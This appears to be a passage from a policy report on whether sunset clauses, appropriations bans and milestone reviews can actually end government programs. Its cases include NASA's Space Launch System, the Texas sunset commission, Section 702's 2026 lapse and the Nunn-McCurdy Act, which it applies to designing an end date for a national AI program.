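Defenders of SLS can point to a working heavy rocket that has carried a crew safely, and to the engineers and suppliers NASA kept. They can also argue that stopping in 2010 would have thrown away $9 billion of work for a plan with little more funding. Scott Pace, a former White House space official, told MIT Technology Review in 2009 that all the Augustine Committee's options were affordable if the government restored $3 billion and used a more realistic inflation rate. Above all, Congress decides how to spend public money. It disagreed with the president's proposal and passed a law to do something else, and the Senate committee approved its bill by a unanimous voice vote.

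Critics reply that the rocket did not close the gap in American crewed launches, which was Congress's reason for hurrying. The United States could not launch its own astronauts from the shuttle's last flight in 2011 until 2020, when SpaceX did so under the commercial program that Obama had wanted to expand. Critics also doubt that Congress chose the best rocket, because it settled much of the design before NASA had compared the alternatives.

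The strongest argument for SLS is that an elected government is free to keep a program it wants, so the program's survival is not in itself a failure. But Congress agreed to cancel Constellation, then used the cost of leaving its contracts as a reason to build the successor out of them. A government that thought a program was dangerous, rather than late and expensive, could not accept that outcome.

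The 2010 decision passed two of the three tests of cancellability but failed the third, because the program did not stay stopped. The government as a whole had the legal power to end it, although the president could not do so alone and NASA had to wait more than a year after his proposal for permission to stop paying. The cost of cancellation was also bearable, at less than $1 billion for contracts on which NASA was spending more than $2 billion a year.

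### What the law would have needed to say

To prevent reconstitution, the 2010 act would have needed at least four provisions that it lacked.

1. An order to end the contracts by a fixed date, with money to pay the termination costs. The act did the reverse when it told NASA to modify the contracts in order to avoid those costs. The same companies could still have competed for later work.
2. A sentence lifting the rider. Without one, a program that Congress had agreed to replace went on receiving money for six months.
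3. A ban on spending money from any law, at any agency, on a successor defined by its function and its parts. A ban on "Constellation" alone would not have touched SLS. The drafters could have barred any large government rocket that used Constellation's contracts or hardware.
4. A condition for lifting that ban, such as a separate vote after an independent comparison with other designs. The ban would also have to be written as permanent, because conditions in a yearly appropriation normally lapse with it.

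These provisions would have broken up the teams that the senators wanted to keep and made the $9 billion of earlier work much less useful. They also could not have bound a later Congress, which can repeal any statute. They could only have made the program's return slower and more visible, so that its supporters had to argue for it openly.

Exceptions can defeat a ban as well. In 2003 Congress cut off money for Total Information Awareness, a Pentagon project to find terrorists by searching huge collections of personal data, but exempted some work described in a classified annex. The journalist Shane Harris reported in 2006 that parts of the project had moved to a research office at the National Security Agency under new names. Parts of a national AI program would probably be secret too, so a ban on its successor would have to cover classified budgets, and someone outside the program would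 need clearance to check them.

Defining the successor would also be harder for AI than for a rocket. Building and launching a heavy rocket takes a factory and a launch pad, but a team with a copy of the model weights could resume work in an ordinary commercial data center. A ban that covered only the old program's contracts and buildings would miss that team. Congress could catch more successors by banning the training of any model with more than a set amount of computing power, but it would have to keep lowering the limit as developers learned to do the same work with less.

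## Do sunset clauses end programs?

Constellation would have continued indefinitely unless Congress acted to end it. A sunset clause reverses that default, so a program ends unless the legislature votes to keep it. Repealing a US law normally requires the House, the Senate and the president to agree, but with a sunset clause any one of them can usually end the law by refusing to renew it. According to Gersen's *Temporary Legislation* (2007), Elbridge Gerry argued in the first Congress that without an end date, the president or a single chamber could block a repeal.

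The federal ban on assault weapons shows how much the default can matter. Congress passed it in 1994 with a ten-year limit. In March 2004 the Senate voted 52 to 47 to extend the ban, but the bill containing the extension failed. The House never voted on an extension, and the ban ended that September. Opponents could hardly have passed a repeal in the same Senate.

### Four devices with the same name

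Americans use the word "sunset" for four legal devices, which differ in what happens if nobody acts.

Some sunset clauses end an agency. Congress created the Federal Energy Administration in 1974 under a law set to expire in June 1976. It extended the law to the end of 1977 but moved the agency's work into the new Department of Energy before then.

Other sunset clauses end a power but leave the body in place. Under a 1978 law, a panel of judges could appoint independent counsels to investigate senior officials. Congress renewed the law several times, then let it expire in 1999. The Justice Department has since appointed special counsels under its own regulations.

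An end date can also apply only to an authorization of appropriations, the part of a statute where lawmakers tell the appropriations committees how much funding they have in mind for a program. The Congressional Research Service's lists of health provisions that are about to expire include powers to act but generally omit authorizations of appropriations.

Some laws only set a date for a review. This is not strictly a sunset clause, because the body under review continues regardless of what the reviewers find.

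| What expires | Example | If nobody acts | How the work can continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| A body | Texas Lottery Commission, 2025 | It closes, usually after a wind-down | Another agency takes it over |
| A power | Independent counsel law, 1999 | The body stays but loses the power | Another law or regulation grants a similar power |
| An authorization of funds | NASA's 2010 act, which set funding only through 2013 | The program keeps its legal powers and needs only an appropriation | Congress appropriates money as before |
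| Nothing | River authorities in Texas, which have only a review date | The body continues | It needs no new decision |

### The experiment in the states

The Colorado chapter of Common Cause, a public interest group, popularized sunset laws after struggling to reform the state's regulatory agencies, according to the Congressional Research Service (2011). Colorado passed the first sunset law in 1976, setting dates on which regulatory boards would close unless the legislature renewed them. By 1981, 36 states had a sunset law of some kind.

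The laws varied in which agencies they covered. In the Council of State Governments' *Summary of Sunset Legislation*, comprehensive laws cover every agency created by statute, while regulatory laws cover mainly licensing boards and similar bodies. Selective laws cover a chosen list of agencies, and discretionary laws let a review board decide which agencies to examine.

Common Cause reported that states had ended 271 boards and agencies by 1982, apparently after about 1,500 reviews. Richard Kearney's *Sunset: A Survey and Analysis of the State Experience* (1990) put the total at 325 by January 1989. If the two counts are comparable, states ended 271 bodies in the first six years but only 54 in the next six or seven. Legislatures reorganized or merged many others.

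Most of what sunset laws ended was minor. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi, whom Gersen quotes, wrote in 1982 that they had abolished only trivial regulations, which legislatures would probably have repealed anyway. Common Cause responded, in effect, that closures were not the aim. Its survey results, in a document from the Alaska Legislature, describe the purpose as better agencies and less regulation rather than smaller budgets. Two-thirds of respondents in sunset states named efficiency and accountability as main benefits. Legislators could document savings in at least one-sixth of the states that carried out reviews, a low share for a reform promoted as a way to cut waste.

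States soon lost enthusiasm for sunset laws. Kearney found that a dozen had already repealed or suspended theirs. Of the 45 states that answered a 2001 survey, described in the Center for Effective Government's *Sunset Commissions* (2006), 32 had tried sunset reviews and half of those had given them up. South Carolina dropped its program in 1998 because the reviews cost far more than the state gained by eliminating programs. Alabama's legislature had taken on so many reviews at once that it could not evaluate the agencies seriously. Florida repealed its law in 2011, according to the Mercatus Center.

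### Texas

Texas has had a sunset system since 1977. A commission of ten legislators and two members of the public reviews 134 bodies on a schedule, and most come up for renewal every 12 years. Each agency first evaluates itself. The commission's staff, who have access to closed meetings and privileged documents, then assess whether the state still needs the agency and publish their recommendations. After a public hearing, the commission votes on its own recommendations, and legislators introduce a bill to continue the agency. If no such bill passes, the agency has up to a year to close.

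The Texas Sunset Advisory Commission's *Sunset in Texas* (2025) reports 603 reviews since 1977, with 42 agencies and programs abolished and 54 others consolidated. About 7 percent of reviews led to abolition and 9 percent to a merger, and in the other 84 percent the agency or program continued. If reviews come about 12 years apart, the abolition rate is roughly 0.6 percent a year. Berry, Burden and Howell's figures imply about the same rate for federal programs in their second decade, and most of those programs faced no comparable process. State boards and federal programs are too different for this comparison to prove that the Texas law has no effect, but it shows little sign of a large one.

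Texas has had more success in changing agencies than in ending them. The legislature has enacted 80 percent of the commission's statutory recommendations since 2001. By its own estimate, the commission has produced $1.1 billion in savings and new revenue since 1985, or $17 for every dollar the state has given it. It expects net savings of $135 million over five years from the 2025 session, none of it from abolishing agencies. A plan to move prisoners into rehabilitation programs sooner is expected to save more than that net total on its own.

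In the same session, Texas did let an agency expire. The sunset commission had found that the Texas Lottery Commission was passive and had no clear vision for its future. Legislators passed neither of the bills that would have continued it, and it ceased to exist on September 1, 2025. But the lottery itself continues, because another law moved it to the state's licensing department, with a new end date in 2029.

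When nobody else can take over an agency's work, Texas keeps the agency open. In 2009 the bill to continue the Department of Transportation failed, and legislators held a short special session to keep it open, according to the Texas Comptroller. In 2017 Lieutenant Governor Dan Patrick blocked a bill to continue several agencies, including the Texas Medical Board, which licenses doctors. He used the board's deadline as leverage for a special session on property taxes and on which bathrooms transgender people could use, though the board had little to do with either subject.

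Even when a sunset clause abolishes an agency, some of its obligations continue. Under the Texas Sunset Act, an abolished agency's uncommitted money lapses, but its contracts and bonds remain valid. The governor chooses another agency to carry them out, which can include finishing construction projects. Under a similar law, another department could finish building a national AI program's data centers after the program was abolished.

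### Did the laws improve state finances?

A recent study by Tanner Jones and Ryan Quandt found a much more favorable result, although it measured economic output rather than government spending. It used about 60 years of data to compare states that had adopted sunset laws with states that had not. Quandt's summary for the Archbridge Institute, *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws*, reports that adoption was associated with an average rise of about 27 percent in real output per person within ten years, or roughly $9,000.

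This estimate is too large to take at face value. The Texas commission, which has an incentive to count generously, claims $1.1 billion in gains over 40 years in a state that now produces more than $2 trillion a year. Closing licensing boards and merging agencies could hardly make a state a quarter richer. The estimate shrank when Jones and Quandt excluded states without a close match, and the effects were small or negative for some groups of adopting states. It seems more likely that the adopting states were growing faster for other reasons.

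The estimated gains tapered off about five years after adoption. Quandt suggests that the first reviews cleared a backlog of weak agencies, and that the remaining agencies then learned how to survive. The survey counts fit this explanation, since most closures came early.

### Half a trillion dollars after the deadline

The Congressional Budget Office's *Expired and Expiring Authorizations of Appropriations* (2026) identifies 1,447 authorizations of appropriations that expired before the start of fiscal year 2026. Congress still provided $494 billion for activities under 512 of them. Activities under the other 935 didn't necessarily end, because Congress may have funded some of them through appropriations that the office did not identify.

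These figures have been high for years. Congress provided $461 billion under 422 expired authorizations in 2022, ExecutiveGov reported, and about 44 percent of the expired authorizations counted that year had lapsed more than ten years earlier. The total reached $516 billion in 2024, according to the National Taxpayers Union's *Zombie Programs and a $500 Billion Oversight Failure*. A few big laws account for most of the money. The National Taxpayers Union's *Reform Legislation Would Help Sunset Outdated Federal Programs* attributes $450 billion of the 2025 total to 23 laws.

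The deadlines have so little effect for two reasons. First, the expired provision was usually only guidance about funding amounts, and the law that created the program and gave it its powers often has no end date. Second, House and Senate rules restrict funding for unauthorized programs, but they don't bind the agencies. A member can object to the money during debate, but the chambers often waive or suspend the rules. Once the appropriation becomes law, the agency can normally spend it.

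The 2010 act that created NASA's Space Launch System rocket authorized money for the agency only through 2013. Congress did not pass another NASA authorization until 2017, but it funded the rocket every year in between. An expiring authorization like this would do almost nothing to stop a national AI program.

### Learning or collecting

Gersen, a law professor then at the University of Chicago, argues that temporary laws are especially useful when lawmakers are likely to be wrong. By the end date they know more than when they passed the law. Any panic about a new risk has had time to fade, and lobbyists who expect to return have a reason not to mislead them. He compares this to venture capital, where investors fund a company in stages and can stop after any stage. But he also cautions that legislators may think less carefully about a law because it is temporary, and then renew it with as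 little care.

Alexander Hamilton had made a similar case for the clause in the US Constitution that limits army appropriations to two years. He argued that the deadline would force Congress to debate the army regularly and give opponents a chance to alert the public. Congress has renewed the army's money ever since, so the clause is better evidence that deadlines prompt regular debate than that they end programs.

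Rebecca Kysar, a tax law professor, is the main critic of this view. In *Lasting Legislation* (2011), she disputes that end dates tend to give lawmakers better information or more flexibility, and argues that exceptions in the budget rules undo their intended restraint on spending. In an earlier article on taxes, she argued that recurring deadlines help politicians extract campaign money and other support from groups that depend on renewal. Gersen partly agrees, noting that a series of short deals may be worth more to legislators than one long deal.

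His model of what a law is worth to its beneficiaries helps to show when a deadline would matter. Suppose a contractor earns v each year from a program, and a dollar next year is worth δ dollars today. A program that never ends is worth v / (1 − δ). With a term of n years and a probability r of renewal at each deadline, the value becomes:

V = [v × (1 − δⁿ) / (1 − δ)] / (1 − r × δⁿ)

If δ is 0.95, the permanent program is worth 20v. A program with 12-year terms and a 93 percent chance of surviving each review, about the Texas rate, is worth 18.5v, so the contractor can plan almost as if it were permanent. With five-year terms and an even chance of renewal, the value drops to 7.4v. The contractor would be more cautious about building for the program, but would have a strong reason to lobby every five years.

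Two long-running temporary laws offer some evidence on who is right. The first, which Gersen uses as a case study, is a 2002 law passed after the September 11 attacks. It committed the government to covering part of insurers' losses from terrorism for three years while the private market recovered. Congress renewed it for the fourth time in 2019, extending it to the end of 2027. Insurers and property developers lobbied for the renewals, as Kysar's argument predicts. But Congress also made the terms stricter, which Gersen can fairly call learning. At first the government could pay once an attack had caused $5 million in losses, and now the threshold is $200 million.

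The tax credit for business research fits Kysar's account better. It began in 1981 as a temporary measure, and Congress extended it more than a dozen times before making it permanent in 2015. Companies had to seek each extension, though that doesn't prove that legislators kept the credit temporary to collect from them. Short extensions also made the credit look cheaper, because the official estimate for a one-year extension counts only one year's cost.

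In both cases the deadlines led to bargaining rather than termination. Oh (2015) argues in *The Pivotal Politics of Temporary Legislation* that renewal depends less on the temporary policy than on whether key legislators could accept the permanent law that would replace it. Texas could let its lottery commission expire because the licensing department was ready to run the lottery, but it could not leave its highways without a department. If a national AI program's end date would leave the country with no program while rivals continued theirs, many legislators who disliked the program would still vote to renew it.

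### What makes an end date effective

The record suggests several features for a sunset clause in a national AI program.

An independent review should come before the expiry date. The Texas review staff work for a legislative commission rather than for the agency, and the law bars paid lobbyists from serving as public members if they represent professions or organizations connected with the work of an agency under review. Reviewers of an AI program would need the same access to its records, including secret ones, and they should publish what they can well before the vote. Reviews would also need to happen more often than every 12 years, the longest gap allowed under H.R. 489, a bill in Congress that would create a federal sunset commission. Gersen expects people to treat even a ten-year law as permanent at first. A term of two or three years seems better for AI, although legislators might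 come to renew such short terms by habit.

To stop the spending, the clause should also end the program's legal power to operate, not just its authorization of funds. It should ban the use of money from other laws, which the 2010 NASA act failed to do. The ban should also cover existing contracts, which the Texas act leaves in force.

Alabama's trouble is a reason to stagger end dates, so that legislators don't face hundreds of decisions at once. Texas reviews about 22 bodies every two years. But the parts of one program should expire together, and the Congressional Research Service recommends putting related programs on the same schedule. If the computing contracts expired after the research office, they could become the basis of a new program.

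Renewing a program should require a separate vote. The Texas constitution limits most bills to a single subject, whereas Congress can place an extension in a huge spending bill that members are unwilling to reject. Congress has often kept national security powers in force past their deadlines by attaching short extensions to other bills. In 1979 Senator Edward Kennedy proposed that the president's recommendations on groups of regulatory agencies go to a floor vote in each chamber if the committees failed to act within a year. Congress never adopted the proposal. Such a rule would help, but either chamber could waive it, as both do with the rule against unauthorized appropriations.

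Oh's argument implies that a sunset clause also needs a fallback legislators can accept. The clause could name an agency to guard the model weights and shut down the data centers in an orderly way, and set aside money for both. Without a fallback, the program's supporters could argue that letting it lapse would leave dangerous models unguarded, and they would probably win an extension.

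## What happens when national security powers reach their sunset dates?

A national AI program would probably be partly secret, and its supporters would say that ending it would endanger the country. The same is true of surveillance and counterterrorism powers, and legislatures have put end dates on many of them since the 1970s. Most of those powers outlasted their end dates, some by decades. A few lapsed, including Section 702 of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), which expired in June 2026, although the surveillance under it continued.

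### The Patriot Act powers

Congress passed the Patriot Act about six weeks after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and set 16 of its surveillance provisions to expire on December 31, 2005.

Senators from both parties blocked a renewal bill that December, and Congress needed two short extensions before it reached a deal in March 2006. It made 14 of the 16 provisions permanent and set a new end date in 2009 for the other two, which let agents follow a suspect who kept changing phones and demand business records. A power from a 2004 law, which covered foreign terrorism suspects not known to belong to a group, got a new end date in 2009 too. Critics won some safeguards, including the right of companies to consult a lawyer about a demand for records and challenge it in court. The Justice Department's inspector general also had to audit how the FBI used its power to demand records.

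In May 2011, after three more extensions, Congress renewed all three powers for four years without conceding anything to critics. Senator Ron Wyden, a member of the intelligence committee, warned that Americans would be stunned to learn how the government had secretly interpreted the law, but he could not legally explain what he meant.

In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA), leaked documents showing that the agency was using the business records power to collect logs of Americans' phone calls in bulk. In May 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that the law did not allow this. The three powers lapsed on June 1, and the next day Congress restored them in a new law that gave critics their biggest gain from any of these deadlines. It ended bulk collection after a 180-day transition. Phone companies would keep the records, and the NSA would need court approval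 to request specific ones.

The powers expired on March 15, 2020. The House and Senate had passed different renewal bills, but President Trump threatened a veto and House leaders gave up on renewal. Congress did not restore the powers when it next rewrote surveillance law in 2024. But a transition clause lets the FBI keep using them indefinitely in investigations that began before the deadline.

By then the NSA had already shut down its new phone records program, in early 2019, after repeatedly receiving records it had no right to. A federal privacy board found that the program had cost $100 million over four years and led to only one significant investigation. The administration still asked Congress to make the legal power permanent.

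### Section 702 before 2026

Section 702 lets intelligence agencies make US phone and internet companies hand over the communications of foreigners abroad. The agencies do not need a court order for each target, but a secret court approves the program's rules about once a year, in what the law calls a certification. The program had 349,823 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), from the news site anoni.net. Americans' messages to those targets end up in the same database, where the FBI can search for them without a warrant. Critics have spent most of the renewal debates trying to require a warrant for these searches.

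The surveillance power in Section 702 began as a temporary law in August 2007, with a limit of 180 days. That law expired in February 2008, and Congress did not pass Section 702 until July. Meanwhile, surveillance that officials had approved before the deadline continued. Yahoo challenged an order to cooperate, and the court ruled that it could still enforce orders issued before the law expired. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) treats that decision as a precedent for the current lapse.

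In December 2012 Congress renewed Section 702 for five years without changing it, after the Senate had voted down four amendments.

The next renewal, in January 2018, ran for six years and required the FBI to get a court order before reading Americans' messages in some criminal cases. The rule was so narrow that the FBI reported getting no such orders in its first years, although reviewers found cases in which agents should have gotten one.

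The 2018 law was due to expire at the end of 2023. Congress extended it to April 2024 through the annual defense bill, then renewed it for two years instead of the five its supporters first proposed. A House amendment to require warrants failed on a 212–212 tie. The Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025) describes how Congress banned the collection of messages that merely mention a target and tightened the rules for FBI searches, but also added drug trafficking to the permitted subjects and widened the range of companies that must help. In testimony to Congress, Goitein (2026), a privacy advocate at the Brennan Center for Justice, called that range "dizzying".

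### The lapse of 2026

The new deadline was April 20, 2026. President Trump and House Speaker Mike Johnson wanted an 18-month renewal without changes. In the early hours of April 17, more than a dozen Republicans blocked a five-year bill with limited reforms, and about 20 helped defeat the 18-month renewal. Congress then passed an extension to April 30, according to Newsmax's *Trump Signs 10-Day FISA Fix After House GOP Revolt* (2026).

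On April 29 the House approved a three-year renewal by 235 to 191, but Republican hardliners had attached an unrelated ban on a government digital currency, which the Senate would not accept. The next day Congress extended the deadline again, to June 12. The House passed that stopgap by 261 to 111, according to KIOS's *With no deal on reforms, Congress passes stopgap plan* (2026).

Trump then chose Bill Pulte, a federal housing regulator, as acting director of national intelligence. Democrats who had long supported Section 702 refused to renew it if he would oversee it. On June 5 the Senate voted 47 to 52 against taking up the House bill. According to Roll Call's *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse* (2026), the House rejected another short extension on June 11 by 198 to 218. Seven Democrats voted for it and 19 Republicans voted against it. The law expired the next day.

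Collection continued because a transition clause says any order or authorization already in force "shall continue in effect" until its own expiry date. The court had approved the program for another year on March 17, 2026, so the agencies could keep collecting until March 17, 2027, nine months after the law expired.

Some lawmakers doubted that companies would keep complying. Jim Himes, the top Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said no court had tested the theory, although the 2008 ruling on similar wording supported it. Companies that refused would also have faced fines of $250,000 a day, according to WBAA's *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* (2026). The phone companies kept cooperating, and a House Republican told the Washington Examiner that this made the law very difficult to renew (*Cellphone companies still collecting surveillance data on foreign threats despite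 FISA lapse*).

In November the new director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, testified that the lapse had not substantially reduced the number of foreign communications collected. Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*, a newsletter citing The Intercept, reports that he still wanted a quick renewal so that companies would not start refusing to cooperate. His testimony is credible because he had every reason to report damage, but it is poor evidence on whether the country needs Section 702, since the agencies were still using it. A better test would come after March 2027 if there is no new law, because the government would then generally need a separate court order for each target.

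Congress had not restored the law by early December 2026. Senator Mark Warner, the top Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, said Congress could do so that year only by attaching it to a larger bill, and some Republicans hoped to use the annual defense bill. Demand Progress' *Privacy Advocates to Congress* (2026) announced a letter in which 27 groups opposed this, partly because critics would have more leverage in the next Congress. Himes, who was due to become committee chair in January, wanted Congress to renew the law before then. He predicted that a Democratic Congress would pass "a very different 702".

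As of late October, neither chamber's version of the defense bill included Section 702, and in mid-November it was still unsettled whether the final text would. On December 2, negotiators were still working on the bill, and party leaders were considering merging it with a government funding bill, according to Common Dreams' *House Progressives Renew Push to Strip US-Israeli Military Integration From NDAA*.

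### Temporary powers in other laws and countries

Britain passed the Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act in November 1974, eight days after bombs in two Birmingham pubs killed 21 people. It allowed police to hold suspects for up to seven days without charge and let ministers ban people from Great Britain. The powers had to be renewed every six months at first, and later every year. Parliament kept renewing or re-enacting them until a permanent law, the Terrorism Act 2000, replaced them in 2001, though the government let the power to ban people lapse in 1998. Roy Jenkins, the home secretary who introduced the 1974 act, did not regret it, but wrote in his memoirs that he would have been "horrified" to learn it would last nearly two decades.

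Canada is the best example of a legislature letting such powers expire. After September 11, it allowed preventive arrests and compulsory questioning before a judge, with both powers due to expire after about five years. Police hardly used either one. In February 2007, the House of Commons voted 159 to 124 against an extension. The Liberals, whose government had created the powers, voted to end them. Parliament brought both back in 2013, in a bill that passed its final vote nine days after the Boston Marathon bombing.

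Australia has repeatedly postponed its sunset dates. Its 2005 law on control orders, which restrict people whom no court has convicted, had a ten-year limit. Parliament extended it in 2014, 2018, 2021, 2022 and 2023, the last time to December 2026. But in 2020 it repealed a related power to detain people for questioning, which the security service had never used.

In the United States, a national emergency gives the president extra powers and ends after a year unless the president renews it. This deadline is weak because the president alone decides whether to renew. Jimmy Carter declared an emergency over Iran in November 1979, and presidents have renewed it every year since. Congress can end an emergency by passing a resolution, but the president can veto it, as Trump did twice in 2019 over the emergency he had declared at the Mexican border.

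Emergency powers can also replace a statute that has expired. The Export Administration Act, which controlled sales of sensitive technology abroad, lapsed in 1994 and, after a brief revival, again in 2001. Both times the president declared an emergency over foreigners' unrestricted access to US technology and used a different law to keep the rules in force, including license requirements for companies. The second emergency was the legal basis for the rules until 2018, when Congress passed a new export control law with no general end date. Presidents kept renewing the emergency after the new law passed.

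| Power | Sunset dates | Outcome | What continued anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 Patriot Act provisions | End of 2005, then two dates in early 2006 | 14 became permanent; Congress renewed two | All 16 |
| Three remaining surveillance powers | 2009, 2010, 2011, 2015, 2019, 2020 | A one-day lapse and reform in 2015; expiry in 2020 | Use in investigations that began before the 2020 deadline |
| Section 702 | 2012, 2017, 2023, 2024, 2026 | Renewals with some reforms, then expiry in June 2026 | Collection, until March 2027 |
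| Britain's 1974 terrorism act | Every six months, later every year | A permanent law replaced it in 2001 | Most of the powers |
| Canada's preventive arrest and compulsory questioning | 2007 | Expiry, then re-enactment in 2013 | Ordinary police powers |
| Australia's control orders | First 2015, later 2018, 2021, 2022, 2023, 2026 | Five extensions by 2023 | The orders |
| US national emergencies | Every year | Presidents can renew them alone | Sanctions and other emergency measures |
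| US export control statute | 1994, 2001 | Expiry, then a new law in 2018 | The controls, under emergency powers |

### Why the deadlines rarely stop anything

Legislators take a greater political risk by ending a security power than by keeping one they dislike. Suppose the chance of a serious attack in the next year is 5 percent with the power and 5.1 percent without it. Ending the power raises the country's risk by only a tenth of a percentage point. But a legislator who votes to end it faces a 5.1 percent chance of an attack that opponents can blame on that vote, because it would be hard to show that the power would not have prevented it.

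Officials encourage this fear. Before the 2026 lapse, the defense secretary called the prospect "devastating to our national security" (Homeland Security News Wire, *FISA Section 702 Lapsed on Friday*, 2026). That June, members had less reason than usual to fear blame because many expected collection to continue. If an AI program expired and a rival then made a breakthrough, the program's supporters could blame the people who had let it expire.

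Secrecy makes it harder for critics to argue that a power is harmful or useless. In 2011 Wyden could not describe the practice he objected to, and Congress stopped it only after a leak. The court that approved Section 702 in March 2026 also objected to FBI search tools that let analysts reach Americans' messages without the approvals and records the law requires. By law the government had to declassify the ruling or publish a summary by September 13, but it had done neither by late October, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance*. A deadline lets legislators learn from experience only if they know what happened. An AI program's safety findings could be just as hard to see, so its sunset clause should require the agency to release them to Congress before any renewal vote and set a penalty for withholding them, such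 as a freeze on new spending.

Congress has also attached extensions to bills that members are reluctant to reject. It extended the Patriot Act powers through a defense spending bill in 2009 and a stopgap funding bill in 2019, and Section 702 through a stopgap funding bill in 2017. But tying a renewal to unrelated measures can also block it. The digital currency ban helped defeat the House bill in April 2026, and after the lapse Trump said he would oppose any renewal without his elections bill. Much of what ended Section 702 had little to do with surveillance, so its expiry is weak evidence that Congress would deliberately end a powerful program.

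A transition clause reduces the pressure further by delaying the practical effects of a lapse. Roll Call's *Where has all the FISA fire gone?* (2026) found little urgency to renew Section 702 a month after it expired. This can help opponents, as the anonymous House Republican complained, because supporters can no longer threaten that surveillance will stop as soon as the law expires. But the power also continues after the legislature has refused to renew it. Under Section 702's clause, that continuation is limited because no certification lasts more than a year. The Patriot Act clause depends on when an investigation began, and some investigations last many years.

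A clause like Section 702's could let an AI program's staff finish any training run they had approved before the deadline, even one that might produce the model that worried the legislature. A better clause would allow only the work needed to shut down safely, ban new approvals in the last few months, and set a final date that applies to everything.

Even then, a president might turn to other powers. A week before Section 702 expired, two Republican committee chairs asked the administration to prepare, "if necessary", an executive order to fill the gap. The export control case suggests that such an order can work for a very long time if Congress doesn't object. A sunset clause would need to name the emergency powers a president may not use to continue the program, though a determined administration could still look for one the drafters had missed.

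### Reform as an alternative to ending the power

Some defenders of sunsets can argue that these deadlines did not fail, because a deadline is meant to make a legislature reconsider a power, and fixing a useful power is better than losing it. The 2015 and 2024 laws both support this argument. A fact sheet from Himes attributes more than 50 reforms to the 2024 law, which also turned the FBI's own approval rules for searching Americans' data under Section 702 into legal requirements. Those searches fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025. The program's supporters also feel pressure from the deadlines. Baker (2026), a former NSA general counsel, complained to Congress that close renewal votes had encouraged opponents to campaign relentlessly against the program.

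The deadlines were not the only cause of these changes. The 2015 reform also depended on a leak and a court ruling, and the FBI began tightening its search rules before the 2024 law passed, though the approaching deadline may have been one reason. Goitein says the bureau has failed to track all of its searches, so the count may be too low. Renewal can also expand a power, and the 2024 law widened the range of companies that must help with surveillance.

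Still, the reply is right about surveillance, where much of the harm depends on how agencies use a power, and rules can reduce it. Some dangers of an AI program are similar. Congress could use a renewal to require outside testing or ban certain military uses, and those changes might justify keeping the program. But if the danger is that the program will build a system nobody can control, a reform that lets training continue may not be enough. Reform is also slow. Critics have sought a warrant requirement for Section 702 searches at every renewal since 2012 and had not won one by early December 2026.

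## Do milestone reviews stop failing programs?

A milestone review brings a program before officials when it is ready for a new stage, usually just before spending rises, whereas a sunset clause brings it before the legislature on a fixed date. Governments have used milestone reviews for weapons, spacecraft and railways for decades. The reviews have often found serious problems but have seldom ended the program.

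### How a review works

The Pentagon holds three main reviews for a large weapons program, according to the Congressional Research Service's *DOD Cost Overruns and The Nunn-McCurdy Act* (2025). Milestone A begins technology development, Milestone B begins full engineering, and Milestone C begins production. Milestone B matters most here because officials then set the program's baseline, the estimate against which they will measure later overruns.

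1. The program office shows that it has met the entry criteria. These include technology that has worked in realistic tests, a preliminary design and a plan to pay for the program.
2. It hands over its evidence, such as test results, design documents and a schedule. A separate Pentagon office, Cost Assessment and Program Evaluation, usually makes its own estimate of the cost.
3. Specialists check the evidence and advise the milestone decision authority, the official who decides. For the most expensive programs this is usually the under secretary of defense for acquisition and sustainment.
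4. The official approves the next stage, approves it with conditions, asks for more work, orders a restructuring or ends the program.
5. If the official makes no decision, the program can't sign the main contracts for the next stage. Work under its existing contracts normally continues as long as Congress pays for it.

A program can fail to get approval and still go on spending. For a missed approval to stop an AI program, the government would also have to cut off money for the current stage on a set date.

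A milestone decision can only be as good as its evidence, most of which comes from the program office. In August 2026 the Pentagon cut its independent weapons-testing office and ended the public test reports. It said the cuts would save money, while critics warned of costly mistakes (Terrill, 2026, *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*).

### The Nunn-McCurdy law

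Congress passed the Nunn-McCurdy Act in 1982 to learn about overruns between milestones. The law applies to a weapon's unit cost, which in its broadest form is:

unit cost = (development + production + related construction) / number of units

A program is in "significant" breach if its unit cost rises at least 15 percent above the current baseline or 30 percent above the original one. The thresholds for a "critical" breach are 25 and 50 percent. Congress added the thresholds for the original baseline in a law for fiscal year 2006 because the Pentagon had been able to avoid breaches by revising the current baseline. In the reports for 2005, the first affected by the change, 13 of the 17 breaches were against the original baseline.

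Unit cost can rise without waste. If development costs $10 billion and each of 100 aircraft costs $100 million to build, the unit cost is ($10 billion + $10 billion) / 100, or $200 million. If the Pentagon then buys only 50, the unit cost becomes ($10 billion + $5 billion) / 50, or $300 million, which is a critical breach even though nothing cost more than planned. An AI program that trains one model at a time has no obvious unit, so a similar law would need another measure, such as the total cost of reaching a given stage.

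Since 2009 the secretary of defense has had to terminate any program in critical breach unless he certifies five things to Congress:

- The program is essential to national security.
- No cheaper alternative would meet the military's requirements.
- The new cost estimates are reasonable.
- The program has a higher priority than the programs that will lose money to pay for it.
- Its managers can control the cost from now on.

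A rescued program also loses its latest milestone approval. The Pentagon must restructure it, review it regularly and approve the milestone again before signing certain contracts.

This default is strong on paper because the program ends unless the secretary signs, but the secretary has nearly always signed. GAO's *Trends in Nunn-McCurdy Cost Breaches for Major Defense Acquisition Programs* (2011) counted 74 breaches in 47 programs from 1997 to 2009, and 39 of the breaches were critical. The Pentagon refused to recertify only two programs, an Army reconnaissance helicopter and a Navy missile defense system. It also ended at least five others that had breached, but GAO could not tell whether the breach was the reason. The law ended about 4 percent of the programs that breached if only the two refusals are attributed to it, or about 15 percent if all seven terminations are.

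Most of those breaches came before the 2009 rule, which might have made termination more likely. But the later figures cover only breaches, not terminations. The Congressional Research Service gives 24 breaches, half of them critical, over the ten years beginning in 2012. Its earlier report, *The Nunn-McCurdy Act* (2016), gives 37 breaches for 2007 to 2015, so the two periods partly overlap.

The military does cancel weapons in other ways. The Army canceled many in those years, and almost none of those cancellations can have come from a refusal to certify.

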